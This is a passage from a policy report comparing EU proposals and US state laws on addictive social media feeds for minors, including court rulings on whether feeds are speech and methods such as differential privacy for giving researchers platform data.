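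Three European texts deal with ranking signals or addictive features. Two are proposals and will not become law unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a final version.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it covers | Approach to feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on the protection of minors | Published July 2025, not binding | Under-18s | Rely less on implicit signals and more on explicit ones; autoplay and infinite scroll off by default |
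| KIDS Act | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Under-18s | No design that encourages compulsive or excessive use; implicit signals off by default |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed 11 November 2026 | Consumers of any age | A right to turn off addictive features |

### The 2025 guidelines

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, calls this duty very vague and thinks platforms only got a clearer idea of what it requires when the guidelines on it appeared. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, the guidelines run to more than 60 pages and cover matters such as making minors' accounts private by default.

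An inspector could check the advice on autoplay in a few minutes by opening an account as a 14-year-old and seeing whether the next video starts by itself. The advice on signals is harder to check because the inspector would need to know how large a change is enough. A platform that cut watch time's share of the ranking from 80% to 75% could say it had followed the advice. The Commission's demand that Meta make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" has the same problem.

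A platform that leaves autoplay on has ignored a recommendation but has not necessarily broken the law. The Commission would still have to argue that the platform's measures as a whole fall short of Article 28. The European Parliament has criticised the guidelines for this and wants them to do more about addictive design and engagement-based recommendations. A follow-up document from the European Parliament (2026) mentions an evaluation of the guidelines planned for this year. In the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, members also go further than either bill by calling for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, which children could not switch back on.

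### Who has to prove what

In March 2026 the Commission set up an expert panel to review the evidence on children and social media, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The panel reported on 13 July. Its 156-page report recommended EU-wide restrictions for under-13s and a "safe by design" approach, with platforms taking over responsibility for children's safety (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*). The recommendations were not binding, but the Commission adopted the "safe by design" idea two months later. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said of the KIDS Act that "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*).

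Reversing the burden of proof would reduce the benefit a company gets from not studying its own product. But, as with a holdout experiment, it only works if the law sets a harm margin. For example, a platform might remove autoplay for 5,000 randomly chosen teenagers, keep it for another 5,000, and find that 10% of each group have problematic use. The measured difference is zero, but the one-sided 95% upper limit on any increase from autoplay is about one percentage point. On a service with 10 million minors, that could mean nearly 100,000 more children with problematic use. Without a margin, the company could cite the result as a finding of no harm, even though the Commission could object that it doesn't rule out a large increase.

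Rijo reports that large platforms would have 30 days to file audited compliance plans. Without a margin, an auditor could confirm that a setting is off but would have to judge for themselves whether the service is safe.

### Article 9 of the KIDS Act

Under Article 9, as Galissaire describes it, social media and video-sharing platforms must not design or run their services in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". The article identifies several such designs:

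- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that pressure users to return regularly or risk losing benefits.

The last of these includes streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has used an app. An inspector could use a test account for five days, skip the sixth and see what the account loses. The inspector could also leave an account idle for a week and count the notifications. A prompt to "see what you've missed" clearly belongs on the list, unlike a friend's message. An alert that a friend has posted for the first time in a while is harder to classify, because it concerns a real person but the software decided to send it.

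The word "meaningful" would cause more trouble, because a platform could interrupt the feed every half hour with a screen that disappears at one tap. The Commission already considers such breaks inadequate at TikTok and Meta. Lawmakers could define a break by its form, for instance a feed that stops for two minutes after every thirty, or by its effect, such as 20% fewer sessions of over an hour than in a randomly chosen group without breaks. A definition by form is easier to inspect, but a definition by effect protects better against breaks that users ignore.

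For designs not on the list, the Commission would have to rely on the general ban. It would need internal documents to prove a company's intent. A target for teenagers to open the app more often would show that the company wanted more use, but not that it wanted excessive use. Under the "likely" standard, a regulator doesn't have to prove motive and can act before anyone has been harmed, but it has to predict an effect and needs to know how probable that effect must be.

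"Compulsive" is close to what questionnaires on problematic use measure, so an experiment could test for it. "Excessive" is much less clear. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, define it as more than three hours a day on online platforms. They note a link between such use and depression and anxiety, but the correlation does not show which came first. The KIDS Act contains a different figure for 13- and 14-year-olds, whose parents could set up accounts limited to one hour a day on each service. A 14-year-old who spent an hour on each of four such accounts would exceed the three-hour threshold even though every platform had kept to its limit, and it would be hard to say which of the four had encouraged the excess.

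### A list that needs no measure of harm

The bill's age limit avoids this kind of argument. Under Article 6, children under 15 could not open their own account on a service that poses a risk to them, and Rijo lists five features, any one of which makes a service risky:

- livestreaming to an unlimited audience
- contact with people outside the user's existing connections
- recommendations based on profiling
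- recommendations of people or content from outside those connections
- interface features that allow uninterrupted viewing, reward interaction or automatically prompt people to come back.

An inspector could probably check for the listed features in an afternoon with a test account, without measuring anyone's mood or sleep. But the list is a crude measure of risk. Dreyer points out that every large platform has at least one of the features, so the age limit would cover all of them, and that small services get no exemption. If a platform stopped predicting watch time and ranked posts by whether users later regretted seeing them, it would still be profiling its users. The age limit in Article 6 would therefore still apply, even though the platform had made its feed safer, perhaps at some expense.

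### Article 10 and the choice of signals

Article 10 deals with recommender systems. According to Rijo, platforms would have to design them so that they do not exploit a minor's vulnerability or attention, and evaluate them with metrics that capture quality, safety and mental-health outcomes. Four more specific duties follow:

1. Give priority and primary weight to preferences that users state explicitly.
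2. Disable by default any recommendations driven by implicit engagement-based signals from a minor's behaviour.
3. Do not rely on personal data collected outside the service.
4. Do not expose minors to recommended content that puts their privacy, safety or security at risk, including where the risk comes from repeated exposure.

The ban on outside data and the default on implicit signals are the easiest to check. An inspector with access to the system could look at its inputs. Without access, she could open pairs of new accounts with the same stated interests, then linger on dieting videos with one account in each pair and skip them with the other. Feeds differ a little by chance, so she would also need some pairs in which both accounts behave identically. If the two feeds differed much more in the first set of pairs than in the second, the system would be using viewing behaviour.

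A platform could pass this test and still serve a very compulsive feed. The default covers only signals from a minor's own behaviour, so the platform could rank videos by how long adults watch them and show the top-ranked ones to everyone under 18. That feed would use no implicit data about the minors watching it, but would still be made up of the videos that adults find hardest to stop watching.

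Predicted survey answers raise a similar problem. Meta could call the output of its Reels survey model a user preference, even though much of the data behind it is behavioural. Recital 28 of the bill defines implicit engagement-based signals, but recitals in EU laws only guide interpretation. A definition in Article 10 itself would be harder to dispute, particularly if it covered the data used to predict an explicit answer.

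The duty to give explicit preferences "primary weight" matters mainly for minors who turn implicit signals back on. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a platform that she likes football, and it has 50,000 football videos but shows her only 100. If the platform discards everything else and ranks the football videos by predicted watch time, her stated preference rules out most of the catalogue, but predicted watch time determines which 100 videos she sees. The platform could reasonably claim that her preference had primary weight, and she could reasonably claim that watch time did.

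Platforms would also have a strong reason to get minors to change the default. If an app asked minors every month whether they wanted "better recommendations", and each time 10% of those who had not yet agreed said yes, about 72% would have agreed after a year (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). A rule on defaults therefore needs a limit on how often a platform may ask.

The duty to evaluate mental-health outcomes could produce the evidence that is missing elsewhere, but like the holdout duty in the Illinois and Minnesota bills, it would not limit distress. To protect children's privacy, a platform should ask a sample of volunteers about their mood instead of trying to infer every user's.

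### What the default would cost

Galissaire explains that the design duties would apply to every user unless the platform had used age assurance to establish that the person was over 18. This makes inspection easier, since any new account without an age check should have the protected settings. It also makes the bill more expensive for platforms and more intrusive for adults, who would have to prove their age or accept the feed meant for minors.

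On a platform with 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, 40 million people would get the protected feed if a third of the adults skipped the age check, and 30 million of them would be adults. If that feed reduced their time on the platform by 20%, as Facebook's partly chronological feed did in 2020, total time would fall by 8%. If every adult completed the check, total time would fall by only 2%, and revenue would probably fall by less than that, because the Digital Services Act already prohibits platforms from using profiling to target adverts at minors. Adults who want a less absorbing feed could get one by refusing the check.

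### The right to an off switch

The Digital Fairness Act would require platforms to give users, including adults, the right to turn off addictive features (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). The bill would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty specific obligations in a chapter on digital fairness, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Breaking one of these obligations would count as unfair in itself, so authorities would not have to show that the breach had distorted consumers' decisions, as they would under a general fairness test. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for EU-wide infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, which the blog describes as a short time for such a large redesign.

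An inspector could easily check whether a switch exists, how many taps it takes to reach and whether it stays off after an update. She would also have to check that it works, since New York has alleged that TikTok gave users safety tools that did nothing. She can see at once whether an autoplay switch works, but to test a switch that is supposed to make recommendations less compulsive, she would again need to compare pairs of accounts.

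Companies might also follow the letter of the rule but wear users down. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) highlights Article 29, which bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter. A switch that turned itself back on every month would clearly breach this article, but it is less clear whether a weekly message telling users they are missing great videos would.

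The main complaint about off switches is that they leave the work to users, who have to know that the switch exists, find it and decide to use it, although the company chose the feature and profits from it. The default makes a large difference, even though users have the same choice either way. If turning off autoplay reduces a person's viewing by 20%, and 5% of users turn it off, total viewing falls by 1%. If autoplay is instead off by default and 30% turn it on, total viewing falls by 14%.

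There is still a reasonable case for leaving the default alone for adults. Many people like autoplay, and a law that treats them as unable to choose needs better evidence than one that gives them an off switch. The deliberate self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model could use that switch in advance to turn off whatever keeps the impulsive self scrolling. The best time to ask would be when someone opens the app, because the people who most need the switch are unlikely to look for it in the settings late at night.

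### Whether "addictive design" is a sound category

According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two bills are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Critics object that no clinical evidence supports such a category. They note that the World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but not social media addiction, and that a diagnosis describes a person, not an app. They add that millions of people use autoplay without losing control. In their view, lawmakers are blaming a few visible features for problems that have more to do with loneliness, poor mental health or insecure work, and governments should put more effort into counselling and early help.

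Supporters reply by pointing to a mechanism, which the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) describes. Unpredictable rewards activate the brain's dopamine processes, which are involved in anticipation. People repeat the action in the hope of another reward, and over time they may become less able to stop. This could plausibly explain why someone keeps scrolling past dull videos in search of a good one. But fishing also offers unpredictable rewards, so the mechanism alone cannot show how much compulsive use a particular feature causes. Negreiro and Anaç go further and write that platforms are optimised to trigger dopamine. Strictly, platforms optimise predicted engagement, and their ranking systems do not measure any resulting effect on dopamine.

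In a speech reported by Malay Mail (2026), von der Leyen said the risks result from "business models that treat our children's attention as a commodity". This may help explain why companies choose certain designs, but it is not evidence of how those designs affect children.

The critics are right that the clinical evidence is thin, but their conclusion doesn't follow from the importance of loneliness. In a hypothetical population, a fifth of teenagers are lonely. With autoplay, 20% of the lonely teenagers and 5% of the others have problematic use. Without it, the figures are 15% and 4%. Loneliness makes a much bigger difference than autoplay, yet removing autoplay would cut the overall rate from 8% to 6.2%, preventing more than a fifth of all cases. A regulator can also remove autoplay much more easily than loneliness. An experiment that removes autoplay for randomly chosen teenagers could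 test whether the real figures are anything like these.

Some lawyers think addictive design can be defined without a diagnosis of addiction. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* defines an addictive interface as one that makes users spend more time on a service by using big data analytics and one or more behavioural traits. It argues that existing EU consumer law already prohibits such interfaces. But the Commission's review of that law found that the rules were not clear or effective enough against designs that induce digital addiction, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

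Experiments can measure extra time, the first part of the definition, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model longer sessions can also mean a better service. Proving that a design is addictive therefore also requires showing that it works through a behavioural trait, which an inspector cannot see in an app. A list of named features is more practical, because once a law requires autoplay to be off for minors, nobody has to prove in each case that autoplay is addictive.

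Lists go out of date, however, as companies invent features that are not on them. Dreyer notes that the Commission could extend the KIDS Act's list of risky features through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome similar powers in the Digital Fairness Act and want them to cover the entire blacklist of unfair practices. If the Commission gets these powers, the dispute over evidence will shift to its decisions to add features. Lawmakers could require the Commission to publish a randomised test of a feature first, or to order one from a platform that already uses it.

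## American state laws on addictive feeds

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that define an "addictive feed" by the data used to rank it, so nobody has to prove that the feed is addictive. A platform that uses data about a 15-year-old to choose other people's posts for her needs a parent's consent, whatever effect the feed has on her. Minnesota passed a different kind of law the same year, which lets platforms rank as they like but requires them to explain how they do it.

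| Law | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Parental consent for personalised feeds and overnight notifications | Takes effect on 25 January 2027; the trade group NetChoice sued to block it on 23 November |
| California's SB 976 | Parental consent for personalised feeds; private accounts by default | The state may enforce the feed rules while Meta, TikTok and Google appeal; stricter age rules start on 1 January 2027 |
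| Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act | Disclosure of ranking criteria, assessments of quality and product experiments | Effective date July 2025; after NetChoice sued, the state agreed not to enforce it against the group's members until at least 2026 |

### What counts as an addictive feed

The New York State Senate's *Section 1500* defines a feed as addictive if it recommends, selects or prioritises several pieces of media from other users based, "in whole or in part", on information associated with the user or her device. California's wording is very similar.

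The words "in whole or in part" make the rule much easier to apply than the European Commission's demand for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender. An inspector does not have to work out whether personal data account for 80% of the ranking or 1%, because any amount is enough. New York then exempts ranking that relies only on:

- accounts, pages or groups that the user has chosen to follow, or specific posts she has asked for
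- her requests to block particular posts or accounts, or to move them up or down
- a search she has made
- her privacy and accessibility settings, or technical information about her device
- information that is not persistently linked to her or her device and does not concern her past interactions with other people's posts
- the next item in an existing series from the same source.

Private messages are also exempt, as is any ranking a platform needs to do to comply with the law. Platforms can combine these exemptions. The exemption for followed accounts applies only if the platform does not use other information about the user to reorder the posts.

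According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, the state's rules cover ranking based on persistent personal information or previous interactions. An app that adapted to a teenager's viewing during a single visit would therefore need consent even if it kept no record of that viewing afterward.

The definition of an "addictive feed" does not mention autoplay or infinite scroll, so a teenager could watch sixty instalments of one creator's series overnight, each starting automatically, without seeing an addictive feed. New York's later law on warning labels defines an "addictive feature" as an addictive feed, autoplay or infinite scroll (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1520*). NetChoice is challenging that law too.

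### Three feeds under the definition

Suppose the 15-year-old's parents have not given consent, and a platform is considering three feeds for her.

| Feed | What it uses about her | Allowed in New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts she follows, newest first | Her choice of accounts | Yes |
| Videos ranked by how long she will probably watch | Her viewing history | No |
| Videos ranked by whether she would probably call them worth her time | Her survey answers, and the behaviour that helps predict the rest | Almost certainly not |

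The third feed fails because a user who tells a platform that a video was worth watching has not asked for a particular video or creator. Tech Policy Press' *Considering New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act* says the definition also seems to cover a user's demographics and known interests. If so, a teenager could search for astronomy videos today, but the platform could not use that interest to put some in her feed tomorrow. The European KIDS Act would give priority to this kind of stated preference, so a platform might need different default feeds for teenagers in Paris and Buffalo.

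Small changes to the feeds can reverse the result. The first feed would need consent if the platform sorted the accounts she follows by predicted watch time. The second would not need consent if the platform showed everyone the same list of videos, ranked by how long people in general watch them, because the list would use no information about her. The KIDS Act has the same loophole.

### Which platforms, and which users

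New York's law applies to platforms that offer an addictive feed as a significant part of their service. Under the rules, a platform meets this test if its monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time on the platform using such feeds, over any six-month period. An app that people use for four hours a day, including 40 minutes on personalised feeds, would be exempt because the feeds take up only 17% of that time. An app that people use for just ten minutes a day would be covered if they spent three of those minutes, or 30%, on such a feed.

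NetChoice's *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* objects that no platform can measure this share in advance, so the attorney general can decide afterwards who broke the law. A new service, or one that has just redesigned its home page, could cross the threshold without expecting to. The objection is much weaker for an established platform, which can check its logs of how users spent their time over the previous six months.

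Covered platforms must treat every New York user as a minor until an approved method shows that the person is an adult. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that a method may mistake no more than 1% of children aged 8 to 13, and no more than 15% of 17-year-olds, for adults. An accredited third party must test each method every year. A tester can check the 1% limit with as few as 299 children. If the method correctly identifies all of them as minors, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, provided those children resemble the platform's users.

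Until the end of 2026, California requires platforms to restrict feeds only for users they know to be minors. From January 2027, platforms must restrict feeds for everyone they have not "reasonably determined" to be an adult.

NetChoice exaggerates when it says that these age checks force every user to hand over sensitive identifying information. New York requires at least one method that does not involve government identification, and platforms may infer age from an email address or existing activity on the platform. But inferring age from activity means analysing behaviour, and platforms must keep a record of each user's age status, and how and when they determined it, for at least five years. The law could therefore lead platforms to use more personal data to estimate age, even though it restricts the use of such data to rank posts.

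If a minor's parents refuse consent, the platform must still offer the minor the service without the restricted feed. It must also get the minor's agreement before contacting a parent, so a teenager who doesn't want her parents involved can decline and use the service without that feed.

### Whether a feed is speech

The companies argue that choosing posts for a user is a form of speech, like a newspaper editor's choice of articles, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution therefore limits the government's power to restrict it. In the leading appeal decision on SB 976, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit left most of the law in place.

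The panel did not decide whether personalised feeds are speech. Following the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, it said that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial instructions, the more likely the Constitution is to protect it. The Constitution probably does not protect an algorithm that responds only to what users do and gives them what they seem to want, the panel said. NetChoice could not argue the point on behalf of its members, because a court would have to examine each member's algorithm separately.

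The challenger also asked the court to block the feed rules for everyone. To win that, it had to show that the rules' unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones, which required surveying everything the law might cover. The panel wondered whether that included ESPN.com, chess.com and Airbnb. The breadth of the definition, which critics dislike, made the law harder to strike down.

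The panel treated two of SB 976's default settings quite differently:

- **Hidden like counts.** The law stopped platforms from telling minors how many likes a post had. The panel held that this restricts a particular message, so the state had to use the least restrictive means available. It could have encouraged voluntary filters instead, so the rule probably violates the First Amendment.
- **Private accounts.** This setting limits who can see a minor's posts, whatever they say. It therefore faced an easier test, and passed. The panel thought it "logically" reduces screen time and habit-forming use, and cited no experiment.

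Teenagers in California may still get hidden like counts on Instagram, because Meta agreed to them in its August 2026 settlement with most states, and a company can voluntarily accept a restriction that a legislature could not impose.

After the panel's decision, Meta, TikTok and Google pursued their own cases. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila, in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), refused to block the feed rules. He found the companies had not shown that their feeds "convey an expressive message or reflect human editorial judgment", according to MLex's *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law* (2026). He compared the algorithms to a mirror that shows users "their own perceived interests". Later that month he declined to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose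 bid to block California social media law* (2026).

The comparison with a mirror best fits the part of a recommender system that predicts whether a user will reply to a post, since that prediction reflects her behaviour. It fits less well when the company's staff decide how much a reply counts, because two platforms with identical users could then show them very different feeds. Still, not every business choice expresses an opinion. A supermarket may deliberately put sweets beside the till to encourage impulse buying, but it isn't telling customers anything by doing so.

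EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the state, describes adding engagement-maximising features as a "content-agnostic" choice. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, thinks the ruling weakens platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, focuses on minors, arguing that teenagers have a right to receive recommended posts (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). The Ninth Circuit answered that teenagers can still search for any content or follow its creator. That works for a teenager who knows what to look for, but it is less help to one who has a worrying symptom, doesn't know its name and would rather not ask a parent for permission.

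### What the rulings mean for a limit on engagement

The decisions suggest that courts are fairly likely to uphold a state law that restricts the use of personal data or predicted engagement, and much less likely to uphold one that tells a platform which posts to promote. A cap on the share of dieting videos might work well in Europe, but it depends on what the videos are about, so an American court would probably apply the strict test that the like-count rule failed.

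A platform that ranks purely by predicted watch time has a weak claim that its ranking is speech. The claim is stronger if its staff also write rules to demote insults and promote careful reasoning, even if predicted watch time still largely determines the ranking. Companies therefore have an incentive to add a few editorial rules to their value models to gain legal protection, and a judge would have to decide how much editing is enough.

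A limit on measured distress would fall in between. It mentions no topic or opinion, which should help the state defend it. But a company could argue that the distress comes from the content of posts, and that the state is punishing it for carrying upsetting speech. These rulings do not settle that question. The state's position would be stronger if the rule covered only the difference in distress between two rankings of the same posts, since every post would remain available.

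Precise drafting also helps a law withstand vagueness challenges. NetChoice argued that the term "addictive feed" was pejorative and lacked a clear standard. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the definition never relies on the word "addictive". It said, however, that a law that just banned "addictive" algorithms might be vague. The KIDS Act's ban on designs "likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use" would be harder to defend in an American court.

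Courts have not yet applied this test to New York's law. NetChoice argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening adults' privacy (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its judges may follow the California reasoning but don't have to. The restriction on overnight notifications may be especially vulnerable, since Davila blocked California's limits on notifications to minors in 2024 and the state did not appeal. NetChoice has also sued Vermont, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026). In June, however, the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision that Mike Masnick attributes to "moral panic" in *Netchoice stories* (Masnick and Gellis).

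### Minnesota's alternative

Minnesota requires platforms to disclose how their ranking systems evaluate content and how they "impose limits on user engagement", according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*. Platforms must also disclose how they assess quality for users and what product experiments they run. Attorney General Keith Ellison says in the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* that companies have tested addictive algorithms on Minnesotans "effectively in secret".

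TikTok's experiment with its 2021 safety change supports his point, because the users it left on the old version had no way of knowing that it had done so. Disclosure could also give researchers causal evidence that New York's and California's feed rules will never produce. But disclosure is harder to verify than a chronological feed. A company could write that it considers "many signals, including engagement", which would be true and almost useless. To be testable, the duty would have to cover specific figures that an auditor could check, such as weights and experimental results.

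NetChoice argues that forcing companies to explain their ranking violates the First Amendment just as restricting it would. MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law* describes the 2025 agreement to postpone enforcement. California's experience is discouraging for Minnesota. SB 976 required companies to report each year how many minors used their services and how many parents had lifted the restrictions, but Davila blocked that requirement even though it covered only totals. Without those reports, the public might never find out how many minors' feeds the law left unchanged. If 70% of parents consented, for example, most minors would keep the same feed as before.

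### Easy to test, but is it better for teenagers?

An inspector can test a rule based on inputs without a questionnaire, health data or a harm margin, and without any argument about whether loneliness or the algorithm is the cause of any harm. In a purely chronological feed, two test accounts that follow the same people should show the same posts in timestamp order, however differently the inspector behaves on each.

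The rule's drawback is that it treats helpful and harmful uses of personal data alike. If a system detected that a boy had watched sad videos for an hour and started mixing in others, it would need a parent's consent because it would be using his past interactions. Some useful ranking would remain legal, however. The experimental Bluesky feed demoted toxic posts and very prolific posters based on the posts and the people who wrote them. A platform could apply the same criteria to the accounts a teenager follows without using anything else about her.

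Chronological feeds, the most obvious replacement, have had some encouraging results. In the 2023 Twitter audit, chronological tweets made readers less angry. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds, people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, which might help teenagers who lose sleep to scrolling. But neither study measured minors' distress or sleep, and Facebook harmed students before it had a ranked feed, which suggests that chronological order would not remove every problem.

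Chronological order has its own bias towards people who post a lot. If a girl follows nine friends who each post once a day and one fitness influencer who posts thirty times, the influencer supplies 77% of her feed. Other influencers would then have a reason to post more often, and a small experiment would not detect that effect.

New York has set exact limits on the error rate of an age check and requires annual tests of it, but it has set no limit on distress or lost sleep and requires no test of either. Every platform could therefore comply fully even if teenagers became more miserable after January, and a platform could break the law with a personalised feed that made them happier.

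The state could still estimate its law's effect by surveying teenagers in New York and in neighbouring states before and after the start date. If average distress fell by 0.05 SD in New York and by 0.02 SD in the neighbouring states, the best estimate of the law's effect would be a reduction of 0.03 SD. The comparison would work only if platforms kept their existing feeds in the other states and nothing else affected the two groups differently. The state would also need to collect the first round of answers before 25 January.

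## Giving outsiders data without exposing users

A survey of New York teenagers can show whether their mood changed after January, but not whether their feeds caused the change. Testing a rule about ranking requires linking each person's answers about mood to a record of which ranking they had. Finding out why one ranking did worse also requires a log of what it showed them. An employer or blackmailer who obtained these records together could learn a great deal about that person.

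Outsiders have been losing access even to much less sensitive data. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) recounts that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, a year later. She asks who will now be able to check whether the protections in Meta's settlement with the American states work. Restoring the old tools would not be enough for this, because neither recorded what individual users saw or how they felt.

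### When an average gives someone away

The most cautious approach is aggregate reporting, in which a platform hands over only totals and averages. In February 2026 the British regulator, Ofcom, formally demanded figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had been exposed to harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). A regulator can learn more from a count of users than from Meta's prevalence figure, which counts views, and the company doesn't have to hand over anyone's viewing history.

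Averages can still expose people when someone compares them. Suppose a report gives the average distress score of 20 pupils as 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another table gives the average for the 19 who are not new to the school as 0.38. The scores total 8 for all 20 pupils and 7.22 for the 19, so the new girl's classmates can work out that she scored 0.78, even though neither table names her.

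Differential privacy is a method of preventing this by adding random noise to each published figure. The noise has to be large enough that the result would look much the same whatever any one person had answered. Formally, take two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's answers. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results R:

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R)

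The number ε is the privacy budget. With a budget of 1, the girl's true answer can make a result at most about 2.7 times as probable as any other answer would. A smaller budget protects her better but requires more noise.

### How much noise a test can stand

A researcher with distress scores from 200 users might want to publish their average. If one person's score changed from 0 to 1, the average would move by 1/200, or 0.005. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and sets its scale as follows:

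noise scale = largest effect of one person / ε = 0.005 / 1 = 0.005

The average already has a sampling error, because another 200 users would have given different answers. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the sampling error is 0.25/√200, or about 0.018. Adding the noise that protects privacy raises the total error by only about 8%.

The budget covers everything the researcher publishes about those people. If she publishes 100 figures, perhaps for different questions and weeks, and divides the budget equally among them, each figure gets 0.01 and the noise scale rises to 0.5. More than a third of the figures would then be wrong by over half the range of possible values. An average of 0.4 could appear as 1.1, which is impossible, or as 0.1, which is worse because readers might believe it.

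She could instead divide the 200 people into 100 separate groups and publish one average for each. Every person would then affect only one figure, so each figure could use the whole budget. But with two people per group, one person could move the average by 0.5, and the noise scale would be 0.5 again.

| People and published figures | Budget per figure | Noise scale | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
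| 200 people, 1 figure | 1 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| 200 people, 100 figures | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| 31,000 people, 1 figure | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0014 |
| 31,000 people, 100 figures | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0014 |

The last two rows use the number of respondents per group that a holdout experiment needed for a harm margin of 0.02 SD, which is 0.005 on this scale. A regulator can get one average from each group with negligible noise. If the regulator wants 100 figures, the noise is typically about as large as the margin, and the test fails. Differential privacy therefore suits a pass-or-fail test, which needs a few numbers from many people, much better than open-ended research into what went wrong.

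### Facebook's link data

Facebook's first big release of data to academics used differential privacy on a very large scale. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data through Social Science One, a body led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. The main release came almost two years later, in February 2020. It covered about 38 million links that people had shared publicly, with counts of how many users in each country, age group and gender had viewed, clicked or shared each one.

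Facebook added noise to those counts. For a link with millions of views the noise hardly mattered, but for an obscure one it could be larger than the true count. A researcher who used the noisy exposure counts to predict some other outcome would also underestimate the effect unless she corrected for the noise. Georgina Evans and King later published a way to make this correction, which works because Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added.

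In September 2021 the New York Times reported the more serious flaw, which was that the data left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could not determine. Nobody had been able to correct for this because nobody outside Facebook knew about it. The omission came to light after Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook apologised and called it a technical error.

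The missing half probably paid less attention to politics than the rest, so the error was not random. If the politically engaged half saw six false stories a month on average and the other half saw two, the true average would be four, but a researcher using the release would find six. Adding noise hides whether any one person is in the data, but it isn't designed to reveal that 100 million people are missing. An auditor with access to the original records could have found the gap by comparing the number of users in the data with the number Facebook reported to its investors.

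### Enclaves and donated data

Researchers who need more detail than noisy averages provide can work in a secure enclave, also called a secure processing environment. The records stay on a protected server, where researchers log in and run their analysis. They can take away only results that staff have checked for anything that could identify a person. Because the records are exact, a researcher can follow one teenager's feed from her first sad video to her fiftieth. But the protection depends on people and procedures, and a careless check could let through the two tables from the school.

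Who runs the server also matters, because a platform that runs it may be able to see researchers' questions and prepare a defence before they publish. A university or statistical office would be a better host for a test of whether the platform broke a law. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2024) tested the European access procedure with a prepared dataset and a secure environment, and concluded that the arrangements for providing data matter as much as vetting the researchers.

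Data donation avoids the need for a platform's cooperation almost entirely. European privacy law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. A typical study has four steps:

1. A volunteer requests her data from TikTok, for example, and downloads the file.
2. Software on her own computer removes messages, names and anything else the study doesn't need.
3. She looks at what remains and decides whether to send it.
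4. She answers a questionnaire about her mood, and the researchers join the two.

She has consented to the exact use of her data, which is hard to achieve any other way. But if researchers ask 2,000 teenagers and one in ten completes all four steps, they have 200 participants, who may be unusually patient or unusually worried about their own use. A viewing history also leaves out the candidate videos that the system didn't show, their scores and any experiment the user was in. Two hundred donated histories could show how repetitive some feeds become, but they are too few to detect a difference of 0.02 SD between two rankings.

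### Applying under Article 40

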